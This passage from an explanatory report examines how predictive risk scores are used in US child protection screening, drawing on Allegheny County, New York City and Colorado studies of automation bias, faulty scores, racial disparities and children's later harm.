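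The auditors then retrained the model without these features, and its AUC, a common measure of accuracy, fell from 0.739 to 0.737. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen child who experiences the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen child who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The county was therefore marking families permanently for almost no gain in prediction. Removing the features also did little to reduce racial disparity. Among referrals with five or more people, the gap between Black and other households in the rate of recommended investigations shrank from 17.4 percentage points to 15.6.

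The tool also shows screeners one result for the whole household, based largely on its highest-scoring child, so a five-year-old with a score of 5 can be placed in the "high-risk" group because a teenage sibling scored 18. Under this rule, the tool would have labelled 33% of Black households and 20% of other households high risk. Fewer than half of the children who receive the top score are removed from their homes, so it is easy to read too much into even that score.

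The ACLU asked the county for comment twice before publication and received none. The county has answered some of these points elsewhere. In *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*, it told the Associated Press that it counts disability benefits partly because disabled children are more likely to suffer abuse or neglect, and that disabled parents may need extra support. In its FAQ, the county says it left race out because including it did not improve accuracy, though it accepts that other inputs correlate with race. HRDAG's *How Data Analysis Confirmed the Bias in a Family Screening Tool* lists race as a factor, but its argument is about the records that correlate with race. Not every record is permanent, since the FAQ says that unfounded referrals drop out of the data after one year and 120 days.

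New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) uses a tool to predict severe harm to children. According to The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025), the tool uses 279 variables and was trained on cases from 2013 and 2014 that ended in such harm. The variables include the mother's age, the neighbourhood, and the number and length of calls about the child. Senior specialists review the highest-scoring cases, 200 or 300 a month, and may order more interviews or visits. The agency acknowledged in its own audit that, because severe harm is so rare, the predictions "are more likely to be incorrect than correct". The audit also found that the tool predicted harm better than the agency's older criteria, such as whether the child was under one.

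ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the tool flags a case. A caseworker who doesn't know about a flag can't defer to it or challenge it, but she may receive orders that resulted from it. ACS replies that staff make every decision, that it checks the tool's performance across racial groups, and that few cases end in removal. It has not studied whether the extra review changes outcomes, and says an experiment to test this isn't feasible. But because ACS can review only the top few hundred cases, it could at least compare outcomes for cases just above the cut-off with those just below it.

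Defector, in an article hostile to ACS, reports that the agency had six algorithms by August 2026 and that the original one counted past contact even when investigators had found nothing. The lawsuit described in *Mother sues NYC, saying ACS harassed her family with false abuse reports* (Max, 2026) shows why that matters. Katie Valdez says that caseworkers visited for more than a year and searched her children's bodies for signs of abuse. Her former partner later pleaded guilty to filing false reports. ACS says that state law requires it to assess the home after every report, even one that may be malicious. That requirement may justify the visits, but it does not justify treating their number as evidence about the mother. Nothing suggests that the algorithm prompted these visits, and if it did count the reports, Valdez would probably never know.

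### When the person is a child

When a bank wrongly refuses an adult a loan, the adult knows and can complain. A nine-year-old like Leah depends on adults to complain for her, whatever her legal rights. Her mother has a reason to object if an agency investigates needlessly, but if the agency wrongly closes the referral, the adult best placed to object may be the one hurting her. Complaints therefore reveal false positives more readily than false negatives.

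Parents can struggle to contest a decision too. Lauren and Andrew Hackney, who have developmental disabilities, took their baby to a Pittsburgh hospital when she refused her bottles and became dehydrated. Officials placed her in foster care and would not disclose any score to the parents. The Associated Press could not establish that a score caused the removal, and a malnourished baby might well have prompted an investigation without one. But the case shows how little time there is to correct a mistake, because a court can return a child but cannot restore the time the family spent apart. The girl was eight months old when she entered hospital. By the time doctors diagnosed a disorder affecting her sense of taste, which her parents think explains the feeding problem, she was two and had spent more than half her life away from them.

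Children also change quickly while their records stay the same. Charity Chandler-Cole entered foster care as a teenager after she was arrested for shoplifting underwear for her younger sister. She now runs an organisation that helps foster children in Los Angeles, and worries that an algorithm could still count her history against her. In New York, Davene Roseborough told Defector that she was physically and sexually abused in foster care between the ages of eight and 18. The city later placed her son in care for five years, and he was abused there too. Neither woman could show that an algorithm had used her past. But one factor in the New York tool is whether a parent was abused as a child, so failing to protect a girl from abuse can later raise her children's scores.

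Wrongly leaving a child in an unsafe home can be fatal. In Suffolk County, New York, deaths from abuse and neglect reached a ten-year high, according to *Suffolk County child abuse, neglect deaths reached 10-year high* (Valeeva and D'Auria, 2026). The county had told the state that many of its staff were inexperienced. Removing more children as a precaution does not solve the problem, because foster care has its own dangers and repeated moves can be traumatic.

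People who have been through the system tend to be sceptical of scores. For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) held workshops with 35 people, mostly affected parents and child welfare workers. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that current predictive models would improve outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. One participant, a former foster youth who ran a private agency, argued that six past cases mean the system failed to help six times: "It's measuring the system." Some workers feared they would be blamed more if they disagreed with a score and a child then died, which gives some support to the idea that fear of blame encourages workers to defer to scores.

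The researchers recruited many of the parents through an advocacy organisation, so the split is weak evidence about parents in general. They also excluded under-18s and included few people who had grown up in care. Just Tech's *Biomedical surveillance in the child welfare system* draws on interviews with 13 Black parents in New York, who were also adults. The views of children these tools currently affect are almost entirely missing.

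### The case for statistical prediction

None of this shows that workers would do better alone. Before Allegheny introduced its tool, screeners had the same records but little time to make sense of them. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, they screened out one in four of the children whom the model rated highest risk, and nine in ten of those children were referred again within two years. They also screened in 48% of the lowest-risk cases, only 1% of which led to removal. The comparison favours the model because it uses outcomes the model was built to predict. Still, it is hard to defend investigating so many of the lowest-risk families while closing referrals for children who are nearly always referred again.

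Human judgement can be prejudiced as well. In interviews for a 2020 report that ACS commissioned, its staff said the agency was more punitive towards Black families. A model trained on their decisions may reproduce that prejudice, but abandoning the model would leave the same staff making the decisions. An auditor can retrain a model without a suspect variable and measure the difference, as the ACLU did, which is impossible with a human screener.

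Psychologists have compared statistical prediction with expert judgement for about 70 years. In 1996 Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies and concluded that most favoured the statistical method, although experts did better in some. Zhu, Pan and Zhao (2025), in *Assessing the Predictive Validity of Risk Assessment Tools in Child Health*, pooled 28 studies of tools for assessing risks to children and found a different ranking. Structured clinical judgement, in which a professional works through set questions but makes the final decision, had the highest average AUC, at 0.751. Actuarial tools, which calculate a risk by formula, averaged 0.662, and checklists based on expert consensus averaged 0.580.

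That result supports a middle course but not unaided judgement, since all the tools gave people some structure. The studies also covered different tools and groups of children, and an earlier pooled analysis had put actuarial tools ahead. Only one tool in the set ran on a computer using administrative records, as Allegheny's does, and its AUC was 0.760. The average of 0.662 comes mostly from questionnaires and forms, so it is not a reliable guide to how well such models perform.

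The response to a flag matters as much as its accuracy. Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, point out that simple eligibility rules for home-visiting programmes also select many families in which maltreatment would never occur. A model could direct that help better, and a false positive would then mean an unnecessary offer of support instead of an investigation. Vaithianathan led the team that built Allegheny's tool, so she has an interest in the argument, but the argument is strong if families can refuse the offer safely. Some of Stapleton's participants doubted that families could, because asking for help can itself lead to a report.

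### What a person can add

A worker who rereads the same records as a model and weighs them differently has no obvious advantage over it. Her advantage is knowing what the records leave out, such as what the caller said. *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (2022) compares caseworkers' notes with the risk forms the same workers completed and finds that the notes include context missing from the forms, such as factors that protect the child. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026), Wildeman reports caseworkers' complaints that the scores give too much weight to history and too little to context.

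Workers do not always use this advantage well. When a social worker asked Andrew Hackney how often he fed the baby, he answered "two times a day", and she scolded him. He had taken the question literally and left out the times the baby's mother, grandmother and aunt fed her. The social worker would have learned this by asking one more question.

Leah might supply the missing facts herself, by telling a social worker how she got the bruise or that there is never any food by Thursday. A score cannot take account of what she says unless someone asks her and records the answer. It also doesn't show what would help. A girl whose mother's wages run out before payday could get the same score as a girl whose mother's boyfriend hits her, although the first needs food and money at home and the second may need to leave home that night.

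## Do child protection workers follow risk scores?

Much of the best evidence on this question comes from Allegheny County, where researchers have studied one child abuse hotline for years. Part of that evidence exists because a software fault gave the county's call screeners some wrong scores for more than two years without their knowledge. It would have been unethical for researchers to do this deliberately.

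### How the Allegheny tool works

If Leah's school were in Pittsburgh, a screener would take its call, question the caller, look up the family in the county's databases and then run the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool collects hundreds of facts about the children and adults named in the referral, including earlier referrals, criminal and juvenile justice records, and treatment for mental illness or addiction.

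The county used the first version from August 2016 until late 2018. One of its two statistical models estimated the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years if the county investigated, and the other estimated the chance of a new referral within two years if it did not. The tool then converted each probability to a score from 1 to 20. Each score covered 5% of cases, and 20 meant the highest risk.

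The screener saw only the highest score that any child in the referral had received from either model. The county called scores up to 9 low risk, 10 to 14 medium and 15 or more high.

If any child had a removal score of 18 or more, the screen also showed a "mandatory screen-in" label. Despite the name, investigation was not automatic. Screeners only make recommendations. A supervisor decides every referral and could still screen out a labelled family after recording the reasons. Supervisors often did so, and the three statistical studies described below found that they screened in 63%, 66% and 79% of labelled cases. The studies covered different periods and counted cases differently.

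The second version, from late 2018, predicts removal only. It takes some account of the type of allegation, and it has an opposite label that recommends screening out the lowest-risk referrals. In autumn 2026 Allegheny County's website still described the tool as part of its call screening. NCCPR (2026), a campaign group critical of the tool, reports that a federal judge refused in spring 2026 to dismiss a lawsuit by a disabled couple. The couple say the county took their child because of their disabilities. NCCPR links the case to the tool, but all the defendants are people, so the court may never rule on the score.

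Los Angeles County and several Colorado counties also use decision aids in child welfare, according to Allegheny County (2024). About two-thirds of US states use a version of Structured Decision Making, a risk assessment that workers fill in by hand, so findings about Allegheny's screeners do not describe most American child protection work.

### When the screen showed the wrong score

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined how screeners responded to the faulty scores. The main fault was that the tool's live database queries sometimes returned zero when the true figure was higher, so a family with four earlier referrals might be scored as having none. Most scores were still right or nearly right, and the wrong ones were more often too low than too high. Screeners could see the correct entries when they looked the family up, which made this a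 real test of automation bias.

The researchers excluded referrals without a score, those that the law required the county to investigate, and those about families already under investigation. That left 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017. The tool came into use during this period, in August 2016. The researchers then recalculated each score with the correct data and compared it with the score shown on the screen.

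| Cases | Share screened in |
|---|---|
| Merited the label, before the tool arrived | 58% |
| Merited the label, after the tool arrived | 71% |
| Screen showed the label | 66% |
| Screen showed the label by mistake | 57% |
| Screen showed 11 to 15, but the recalculated score was higher | almost 60% |
| Screen showed 11 to 15, and the recalculated score was the same or lower | about 30% |

The rise from 58% to 71% suggests that screeners used the tool. They investigated about 45% of referrals before and after the agency introduced it, probably because the agency didn't have the staff to investigate more. But they shifted their investigations towards families with high scores.

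Screeners did not simply follow the score, though. Among families with displayed scores around 13, those whose scores should have been higher were about twice as likely to be investigated. The caseworkers who then visited these families seem to have agreed with the screeners, accepting more than half of them for services, compared with 15% of the other families investigated in the same range. Caseworkers do not see the score, so it cannot have influenced them directly, although they may have read the same family history.

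Screeners coped less well with scores that were too high. Below the top band, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families whose scores were right. They also investigated 57% of the families who had the label by mistake. The label may not have caused all of these investigations, since many of the families may have fallen just short of the threshold and looked worrying anyway. Still, the difference in how screeners responded to falsely low and falsely high scores resembles Skitka's finding that people given written scenarios tended to side with whichever source recommended action. Fear of missing an abused child may help screeners avoid omission errors but not commission errors.

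Among families who merited the label, screeners investigated about the same share whatever the screen showed, even when the removal score was more than 12 points too low. If they had simply returned to their old judgement in those cases, the share should have been near the earlier 58%, but it was 71%, and the reason is unclear. Working with the tool may have taught them to give more weight to a family's history. Something else in the office may have changed in 2016, although De-Arteaga and colleagues knew of no new policy. The fault may also have distorted scores most for families with long records, because they had the most entries to lose, and a long record is hard for a screener to overlook.

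The study's most important limit is that it defines a correct score as the one the tool would have shown with the right data, regardless of what happened to the child. If a mother with no official record leaves her toddler alone every night, and the tool gives the family a 3 both on the screen and after recalculation, the researchers would count that 3 as correct. Their results therefore show that screeners can make up for missing data when the data are in a file they can open. They do not show whether screeners can notice that a properly working tool has misjudged a family, which is probably harder.

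### Newer and more experienced screeners

De-Arteaga and colleagues suspected that experience had helped, because the screeners had learned to judge referrals without a score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) examined whether experience made a difference in 28,736 referrals from December 2016 to December 2019. It compared 11 senior screeners, who had worked regularly before and after the tool was introduced, with 16 junior screeners who started afterwards and 49 temporary staff.

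Among referrals with similar allegations, children's ages and other recorded details, each extra point on the score was associated with a rise of about 0.8 percentage points in a senior screener's chance of screening in, and about 1.1 percentage points in a junior's. Over the whole scale from 1 to 20, the rise is about 15 percentage points for seniors and 21 for juniors. Juniors may therefore have relied on the score slightly more. But temporary staff's decisions tracked the score no more closely than seniors' did, so inexperience cannot fully explain the difference.

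A screener's decisions could also track the score even if she never looked at it, because it summarises records she can read for herself. Cheng and Chouldechova adjusted for many features of a referral but could not adjust for everything a screener might look up or hear on the phone. After the county repaired the fault in February 2019, decisions tracked the score much more closely, at about 1.9 percentage points per score point. Screeners might have come to trust the tool more, or the repaired score might have agreed better with the files they were reading. The county had also just introduced the second version of the tool.

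The same study weakens the most encouraging result about faulty scores. Without any adjustment, screeners were 27 percentage points more likely to screen in a family whose score was too low than a family whose displayed score was the same but correct. After Cheng and Chouldechova adjusted for the details of the referral and for differences between months and supervisors, the gap fell to 12 points. More than half of the apparent correction may therefore have come from factors such as a serious allegation, which screeners would have acted on without noticing the error. The remaining 12 points are still good evidence that screeners did not follow the scores blindly.

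Experience made no clear difference here. For families without the label, a score that was too low was associated with an increase of 14 or 15 points among seniors, juniors and temporary staff alike. But at the same score, seniors screened in more families than juniors did. Cheng and Chouldechova had no good record of which children had suffered harm, so they could not tell whether seniors were more perceptive, more cautious or given harder cases.

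### Pressure to agree

Decision records cannot show why a screener agreed with a score. To find out, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) spent about 37.5 hours observing and interviewing nine Allegheny screeners and four supervisors for *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*.

The workers described using knowledge that the scores left out. In one case, the score seemed high mainly because it included the child's father, but the screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, so staff overrode it. In another, the score was low, but staff screened the family in because the caller had described worrying behaviour by a visiting relative whom the score did not account for. Screeners also discounted scores that seemed to reflect "retaliation reports", in which separated parents repeatedly report each other.

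The workers had little idea of how the tool worked, because the county had deliberately told them little so that they could not adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. Some guessed scores before running the tool, or ran it with and without a particular relative to see what changed. One supervisor had seen a score drop from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the information. The workers' theories were often roughly right, but several believed that more people in a referral meant a higher score, when more children actually lowered it.

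Some workers also admitted to agreeing with scores they thought were wrong. An analytics team held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the mandatory label. Nobody had told the workers what rate was acceptable, but they sensed that in some months they had exceeded it. One supervisor said "someone's watching". Overrides also required a written explanation, which workers found tedious. When they questioned a score, they were often told why it was right. By 2021, five years after the tool arrived, workers believed they disagreed with it less than before.

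The laboratory studies suggest a different kind of deference. Dratsch's radiologists probably found the wrong suggestions convincing, whereas these workers doubted the score and screened the family in anyway. The family gets the same unnecessary visit whether the worker believes a wrong score or only defers to it, but training staff to recognise the tool's errors would do little to help a supervisor who has already recognised one and fears the monthly meeting. The interviews also show more directly than Skitka's questionnaire that fear of criticism leads people to follow a machine, although they cover only 13 people in one office.

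Workers' accounts of their own behaviour were not always reliable. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed a recommendation. The researchers then watched the same screener switch from screening out to screening in after seeing a high score, explaining, "I have to recommend it". The score was not high enough to trigger the mandatory label. A survey asking staff whether they defer to the tool would have missed this.

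Workers generally disregarded scores in the middle range, from about 10 to 14, because a number without an explanation did not help them decide. Supervisors and some screeners said the score was most useful when they were unsure, and one screener followed it more when in a hurry. Workers who are unsure or hurried have good reason to want a second opinion, but they are also least able to tell when the score is wrong.

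### The racial gap

The Dutch experiments on selective adherence raised the fear that workers would accept high scores more readily for families they already viewed with suspicion. In Allegheny, the overall pattern went the other way. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared workers' real decisions with an imaginary policy that would investigate every child in a referral with a score of 15 or more and nobody else. (This Cheng is not Chouldechova's co-author.)

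| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 52.5% | 41.2% | 11.3 |
| Tool alone (imaginary) | 71% | 51% | 20 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8% | 52.8% | 9 |

Used alone, the tool would have nearly doubled the gap that existed before its introduction. Workers who had the tool kept the gap to less than half of what the tool alone would have produced. The researchers also tested other cut-offs. A cut-off of 15 gave one of the widest gaps, but the workers' gap was smaller than the tool's at every cut-off.

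Most of the workers interviewed did not describe trying to balance the numbers by race. Several said they ignored race, while five screeners said they considered whether racial bias had affected the report. More often, workers thought the tool gave too much weight to a family's contact with public services, the courts and the child protection agency. Black families have more such contact on average, so workers who gave it less weight would narrow the racial gap without intending to.

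The faulty scores complicate this explanation. Cheng and colleagues based their imaginary policy on recalculated scores, not the ones workers saw. Cheng and Chouldechova found that the scores on the screen were more often too high for white children than for Black children. The displayed scores may therefore have had a smaller racial gap than the recalculated ones. If so, workers could have narrowed the gap partly by following incorrect scores.

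These figures also don't establish that the tool caused the fall from 11.3 to 9 points. The county introduced the tool everywhere at once, so there was no comparison group, and other policies changed around the same time. De-Arteaga and colleagues found a steady overall screen-in rate, whereas these figures show a rise for both groups, probably because the two research teams selected and counted cases differently.

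A smaller gap in investigation rates between groups is not necessarily fairer. If the children in one group faced more danger, investigating both groups at the same rate could leave some of them unprotected. The tool alone would have been right 51.0% of the time, compared with 46.5% for the workers, when "right" meant predicting removal within two years or another referral within two months. But workers told the researchers that they were judging whether a child was safe now, and many saw removal and re-referral as poor measures of that. The comparison therefore does not establish whether the tool or the workers were better at judging immediate safety.

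### Scores that workers could ignore

Allegheny's screeners worked under a rule that made it awkward to reject high scores. Scores seem to have less influence where workers are free to ignore them, although the evidence for this comes from one county.

In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied an unnamed county in the western United States that began using a risk score in December 2021. Like Allegheny's, the score ran from 1 to 20 and predicted removal within two years. It did not factor in the current allegation. Teams of up to three caseworkers and a supervisor met for an hour to decide up to four referrals, or about 15 minutes each. Because of a technical limitation, the county could display the score in morning meetings but not afternoon ones. The county told supervisors to treat the score as one more piece of information,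 and they did not have to look at it.

The full dataset had about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, one for each child in each referral. Haim and Vaithianathan concluded that the score had small effects, mostly on low-risk families. Teams with access to it screened in fewer of these families, and sent more of those they screened in to an informal assessment instead of a formal investigation. They did not investigate more high-risk families overall. The effects faded over time, even though more teams were consulting the score. Workers may have learned from it or stopped caring about it, but the study's data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

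The data were not good enough to treat the morning and afternoon meetings as a natural experiment. The times in the county's records were so unreliable that the researchers could not separate morning from afternoon meetings before the tool arrived, so they could not check whether the morning and afternoon teams had always made different decisions. Their screening analyses also used only 6,845 to about 22,800 observations. The simplest comparison contradicts the main result. After the tool arrived, morning teams screened in 48% of cases and afternoon teams 37%, although the average risk score was the same. Differences in the samples and in the types of referral may explain this, but they make even the direction of a small effect uncertain.

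Some evidence suggests that the way a score is displayed affects decisions. Haim and Vaithianathan compared referrals just above and just below the points where the score changed colour. Most of these boundaries made no difference, but when a referral crossed from orange ("high") to red ("very high"), teams were more likely to screen it in and to order a formal investigation. Families on either side of that line had almost the same predicted risk, so if the finding is right, some were investigated because of the colour of their score.

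Vaithianathan develops such tools, so she has an interest in the results. Small, fading effects do not make the tools look good, which makes the finding more believable. But she and Haim also propose that agencies consider requiring teams to give reasons for screening out high-risk families, which would give the scores more influence over decisions. They think automation bias is less of a worry in this county because a group discusses every referral. That may be true, but a group can defer to a red box as easily as one person can, and a second crew member did not reduce errors in the flight simulator.

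### What makes workers defer

Workers' deference to risk scores seems to depend at least as much on how hard it is to disagree as on how much they trust the tool. Allegheny's workers distrusted the score but sometimes followed it anyway, because rejecting a labelled case took extra work and managers counted how often they did it. In the western county, where workers could ignore the score without consequence, it had little effect. The two places differ in too many other ways for this comparison to be proof. Allegheny's top band was also the only one in which screeners were clearly less likely to act on inflated scores, so the label may have led some of them to examine cases more closely even as it pushed others to agree. Whether approval rules are worth having therefore depends on which effect is stronger.

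Most of the evidence suggests that workers make only partial use of risk scores below the top of the scale, or disregard them. Screeners used the score to settle doubtful cases, junior screeners perhaps slightly more than senior ones, and paid little attention to scores in the middle. None of these studies can show whether the resulting decisions protected children, because that requires evidence about injuries as well as scores.

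The reassuring results also depended on Allegheny's screeners having access to the original records, which screeners at another agency might not have. When the tool lost a family's history, the screener could still find it in those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that if the tool had also displayed the facts behind each score, screeners might have noticed the error sooner. But they might instead have trusted the incorrect summary and never opened the file.

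## Are children safer when workers see a risk score?

The best evidence about injuries comes from a large county in Colorado, where a computer randomly chose which families' scores workers could see. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children whom callers reported between November 2020 and March 2022, and compared the two groups' later hospital visits. The child protection agency has little control over those visits, unlike removals from home.

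### The Colorado trial

Each weekday morning, three or four teams of about five workers reviewed the latest referrals. After each team heard the caller's account, one member, usually the supervisor, opened the tool. It showed a score from 1 to 20 for each child in roughly half the families, with the highest score most prominent, and no score for the rest. The team then talked until everyone agreed whether to investigate. Teams decided to investigate about 30% of referrals.

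The score predicted the chance of removal within two years. It was based mostly on the household's past contact with the agency and not on the new allegation. A score of 1 meant a chance of less than 0.5%, and a score of 20 meant 48%. Managers encouraged teams to look at the score but did not penalise anyone who ignored it. Teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the discussions where they could see it. Grimon and Mills included families whose teams never looked at the score, so their result is the effect of offering workers a score, whether or not they used it.

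Their main outcome is a "harm index" that combines six kinds of hospital visit: urgent visits, injuries, avoidable emergencies, drug or alcohol exposure, assault or self-harm, and diagnosed maltreatment. They measured each in standard deviations (SD) from the control group's average, then averaged the six. They left out the first 30 days after a referral because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit.

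| Outcome | Effect of offering the score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Harm index | −0.050 SD | −0.099 to −0.001 |
| Share of children in the worst 1% on the harm index | −0.88 percentage points | −1.49 to −0.27 |
| Injury visits per child (earlier draft) | −0.060, from 0.210 | −0.107 to −0.013 |
| Visits with diagnosed maltreatment, per child (earlier draft) | −0.0014, from 0.013 | −0.0098 to 0.0070 |
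| Children removed from home (earlier draft) | +0.3 percentage points, from 3.5% | −1.2 to 1.7 |

The earlier draft measured hospital visits only for the 3,431 children referred in the trial's first year. Its headline result was a 29% fall in injury visits (interval about 6% to 51%), or six fewer visits per 100 children. The 2026 version includes all 4,681 children and reports a 21% fall. The intervals are the published estimates plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

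Children probably did better when workers could see the score, but the true effect could be close to zero. The fall of about 60% in extreme harm looks statistically stronger, but the worst 1% of the sample is only about 47 children. Grimon and Mills registered the separate hospital outcomes in advance, but not the index that combined them or the analysis of the worst 1%. Most of the other ways they combined the outcomes gave similar results. Visits for cancer and COVID did not differ between the groups, which counts against the idea that families in one group were avoiding hospitals.

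The randomisation also went wrong for some children. Grimon and Mills dropped 238 children because software had overwritten their original assignment, and another 80 moved from the control group to the score group during the trial. In the earlier draft, when Grimon and Mills assumed that these 80 children had no harmful visits, the estimated effect on the index shrank from −0.061 to −0.047 and was no longer statistically significant.

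Those errors came from the tool's developers, who ran the randomisation. Rhema Vaithianathan's research centre built the tool, and the trial is part of a research programme she leads with Emily Putnam-Hornstein. Neither of them wrote the paper. A Princeton centre paid for the study, and the hospital data came from the state's hospital association. The trial is therefore more independent than a developer's own evaluation, but no team without ties to the developers has repeated it yet.

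Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman (2022) ran a second trial, of a similar tool, in Douglas County, also in Colorado. According to Grimon and Mills, the trial found slightly shorter discussions and some change in investigation rates, but had too little statistical power to detect effects on what happened to children afterwards. The pandemic disrupted it, and its design allowed the same family to fall into both groups. Scores were on or off for a whole team on a given day, so each new referral gave a family another chance of having its score shown. If that chance is one half, a family with three referrals has a 7 in 8 chance of having its score shown at least once. Grimon and Mills avoided this by keeping each household in the same group throughout.

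### Better choices without following the score

Teams that saw the score did not investigate more families overall, or more of the families with high scores. If they had been deferring to the tool, they should have investigated more high-scoring families. Grimon and Mills think the score helped by summarising the family's history, which left teams more attention for facts the score did not include. A team that saw a low score for Leah would know at once that her record was thin, and could spend its discussion (the average was 11 minutes) on the bruise and the missed meals.

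The teams' choice of families supports this account. In the earlier draft, investigators found injuries on 6% of the children whom teams had sent them without seeing a score, and on 11% of those sent after seeing one. Investigators did not normally see the score. The benefit also appeared almost entirely in harder cases. Where a team's notes contained words such as "unclear" or a question mark, children in the score group had a harm index about 0.14 SD lower, but there was no reduction in other cases.

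The meeting notes are weaker evidence. The share of discussions that mentioned siblings or custody rose from 59% to 63%, and the share that used words about time, such as "new", "prior" and "immediate", rose from 65% to 69%. But Grimon and Mills chose these groups of words to fit their theory after an open-ended search of the text found no pattern. People who have just seen a number about a family's past might also say "prior" more often without thinking any better. Grimon and Mills accept that seeing a number, whatever its value, may have prompted teams to consider the family's history.

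The size of the effect is also hard to explain. In the earlier draft, later harm was 0.074 SD lower among the children whom teams with the score did not investigate. These children made up 69% of the sample, so they account for about 0.051 of the total fall of 0.061. Harm must therefore also have fallen slightly among the investigated children, although teams with the score had supposedly picked a more endangered group. Investigations would have had to prevent all of the extra harm those children faced, which seems a lot to expect from a social worker's visit. All these estimates are imprecise, and a smaller true effect would be more plausible.

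The trial resembles Skitka's comparison of students with and without an aid, but it measures only the net effect. Nobody planted wrong scores or identified which real ones were misleading. Some teams may have closed a referral because of a falsely reassuring score while others caught a case they would otherwise have missed, and the average would not show either effect.

The study's results by race are the least certain. Only about 170 of the children were Black. In the earlier draft, among children with below-median scores, teams without the score investigated Black children about 43 percentage points more often than other children. This gap almost disappeared when teams saw the score. But the smallest group in this comparison had 23 children, and the result was not statistically significant in the analysis that Grimon and Mills had registered in advance. Across all scores, the gap narrowed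 by an estimated 13 points, with a confidence interval from a 34-point fall to an 8-point rise.

### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

The trial had no group in which the algorithm decided, because state law requires an investigation for some allegations regardless of the score. Grimon and Mills simulated one. They ranked the control group's children by score and assumed that the top 30% would be investigated, the same share that the teams investigated.

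Where the teams and the imaginary rule agreed about a child, the child's real outcome could stand. Where a team had investigated a child whom the rule would have left alone, Grimon and Mills assumed that the child would have been no worse off without the investigation. This favours the algorithm. The remaining children were those whom the rule would have investigated but the team did not, and nobody can know how an investigation would have changed their lives. For them, the simulation subtracts an assumed benefit, R:

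simulated harm = the larger of (actual harm − R) and (harm with no hospital visits).

Grimon and Mills tried values of R from 0 to 4 SD and consider anything above 1 unrealistic. Below 1, teams with the score did better than the algorithm alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that people and algorithm together "would outperform" automation. The assumption in the algorithm's favour makes the comparison harder for the teams. But the algorithm had no information about what the caller had said, and according to the earlier draft, a better algorithm with richer data might outperform the teams.

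A second exercise tests whether teams should have followed the highest scores more often. Among uninvestigated children with a score of 20, those in the control group later had a harm index nearly 0.6 SD above average. The index was 0.44 SD lower where teams could see the score (p = 0.071), even though these teams investigated no more of the children who scored 20. They seem to have become better at choosing which of these children not to investigate. Requiring them to investigate every child with a 20 would have raised total investigations by a fifth, probably with little benefit. If that is right, a rule like Allegheny's mandatory label is less useful where workers already take the score seriously, although the evidence comes from a small group of children.

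### How people and a tool can each narrow the other's racial gap

Over half of Allegheny County's referrals involve a Black child, so it is a much better place to study race. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) used referrals from 2010 to 2020. Before the county adopted the tool, screeners investigated referrals involving Black children 11 percentage points more often than those involving White children. Afterwards the gap was 3.3 points smaller overall, and 3.1 points smaller among referrals with the same score.

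A simple before-and-after comparison could be picking up some other change in the county. For removals, Rittenhouse and colleagues could do better by using abuse referrals, which the county must investigate whatever the score, as a control group. They compared the change in the racial gap among neglect referrals with the change among abuse referrals:

effect = (neglect gap after − neglect gap before) − (abuse gap after − abuse gap before).

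The tool reduced the gap in removals within three months by about 1.7 percentage points, or 48%. This estimate depends on the assumption that the two gaps would otherwise have moved in parallel. Two of the three authors led the tool's development. The tool showed some wrong scores for much of the period after 2016.

Cheng and colleagues found that Allegheny's workers kept the racial gap far below what the tool would have produced alone. That is compatible with the tool reducing the workers' own gap, because the two studies use different baselines. Suppose screeners used to investigate 80% of Black families with a score of 19 and 65% of White families with the same score. A label that recommends investigating all of them would make screeners more consistent by pushing both rates towards 100%, and the gap would narrow because the White rate has further to rise. Now take a Black family whose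 score of 16 comes largely from years of claiming benefits. A rule based on scores alone would lead to an investigation, but a screener who knows the reason for the score may decide against one, which would offset some of the tool's reliance on official records.

The real results fit the first half of this example, since the effects in Allegheny were concentrated among high-risk referrals, where the label applies. Screeners' decisions there also became more consistent with one another. In Colorado, which had no label, the apparent change was among low-scoring referrals, perhaps because workers who saw a low score felt more confident leaving a Black family alone.

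A smaller racial gap would not be an improvement if it came from missing more Black children in danger or investigating more White families needlessly. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that false positives and false negatives both fell for both groups. This is encouraging, but the evidence is partly circular because they define errors by whether a child was later removed from home, which is also what the tool predicts.

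### Tools that failed or never started

Illinois bought a tool called Rapid Safety Feedback, which warned staff about children at risk of death or serious injury. The advocacy newsletter 17sog reports that the tool gave 369 children under nine a 100% probability of such harm, and over 4,100 children a probability of 90% or more. If those probabilities had been accurate, at least 3,690 of the 4,100 would have died or suffered serious injury. The tool also failed to flag some children whose deaths made the news, and the state abandoned it.

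The first problem was the scores themselves. Workers who believed them would have treated thousands of children as almost certain victims, and workers who had learned to distrust them had no reason to pay attention when a warning was right. The newsletter also cites a 2022 statewide evaluation that found no evidence that the same system reduced severe maltreatment. The vendor had advertised that no child receiving its services in one Florida county died from abuse after the tool was introduced, but such deaths are so rare that a period without any proves little without a comparison group.

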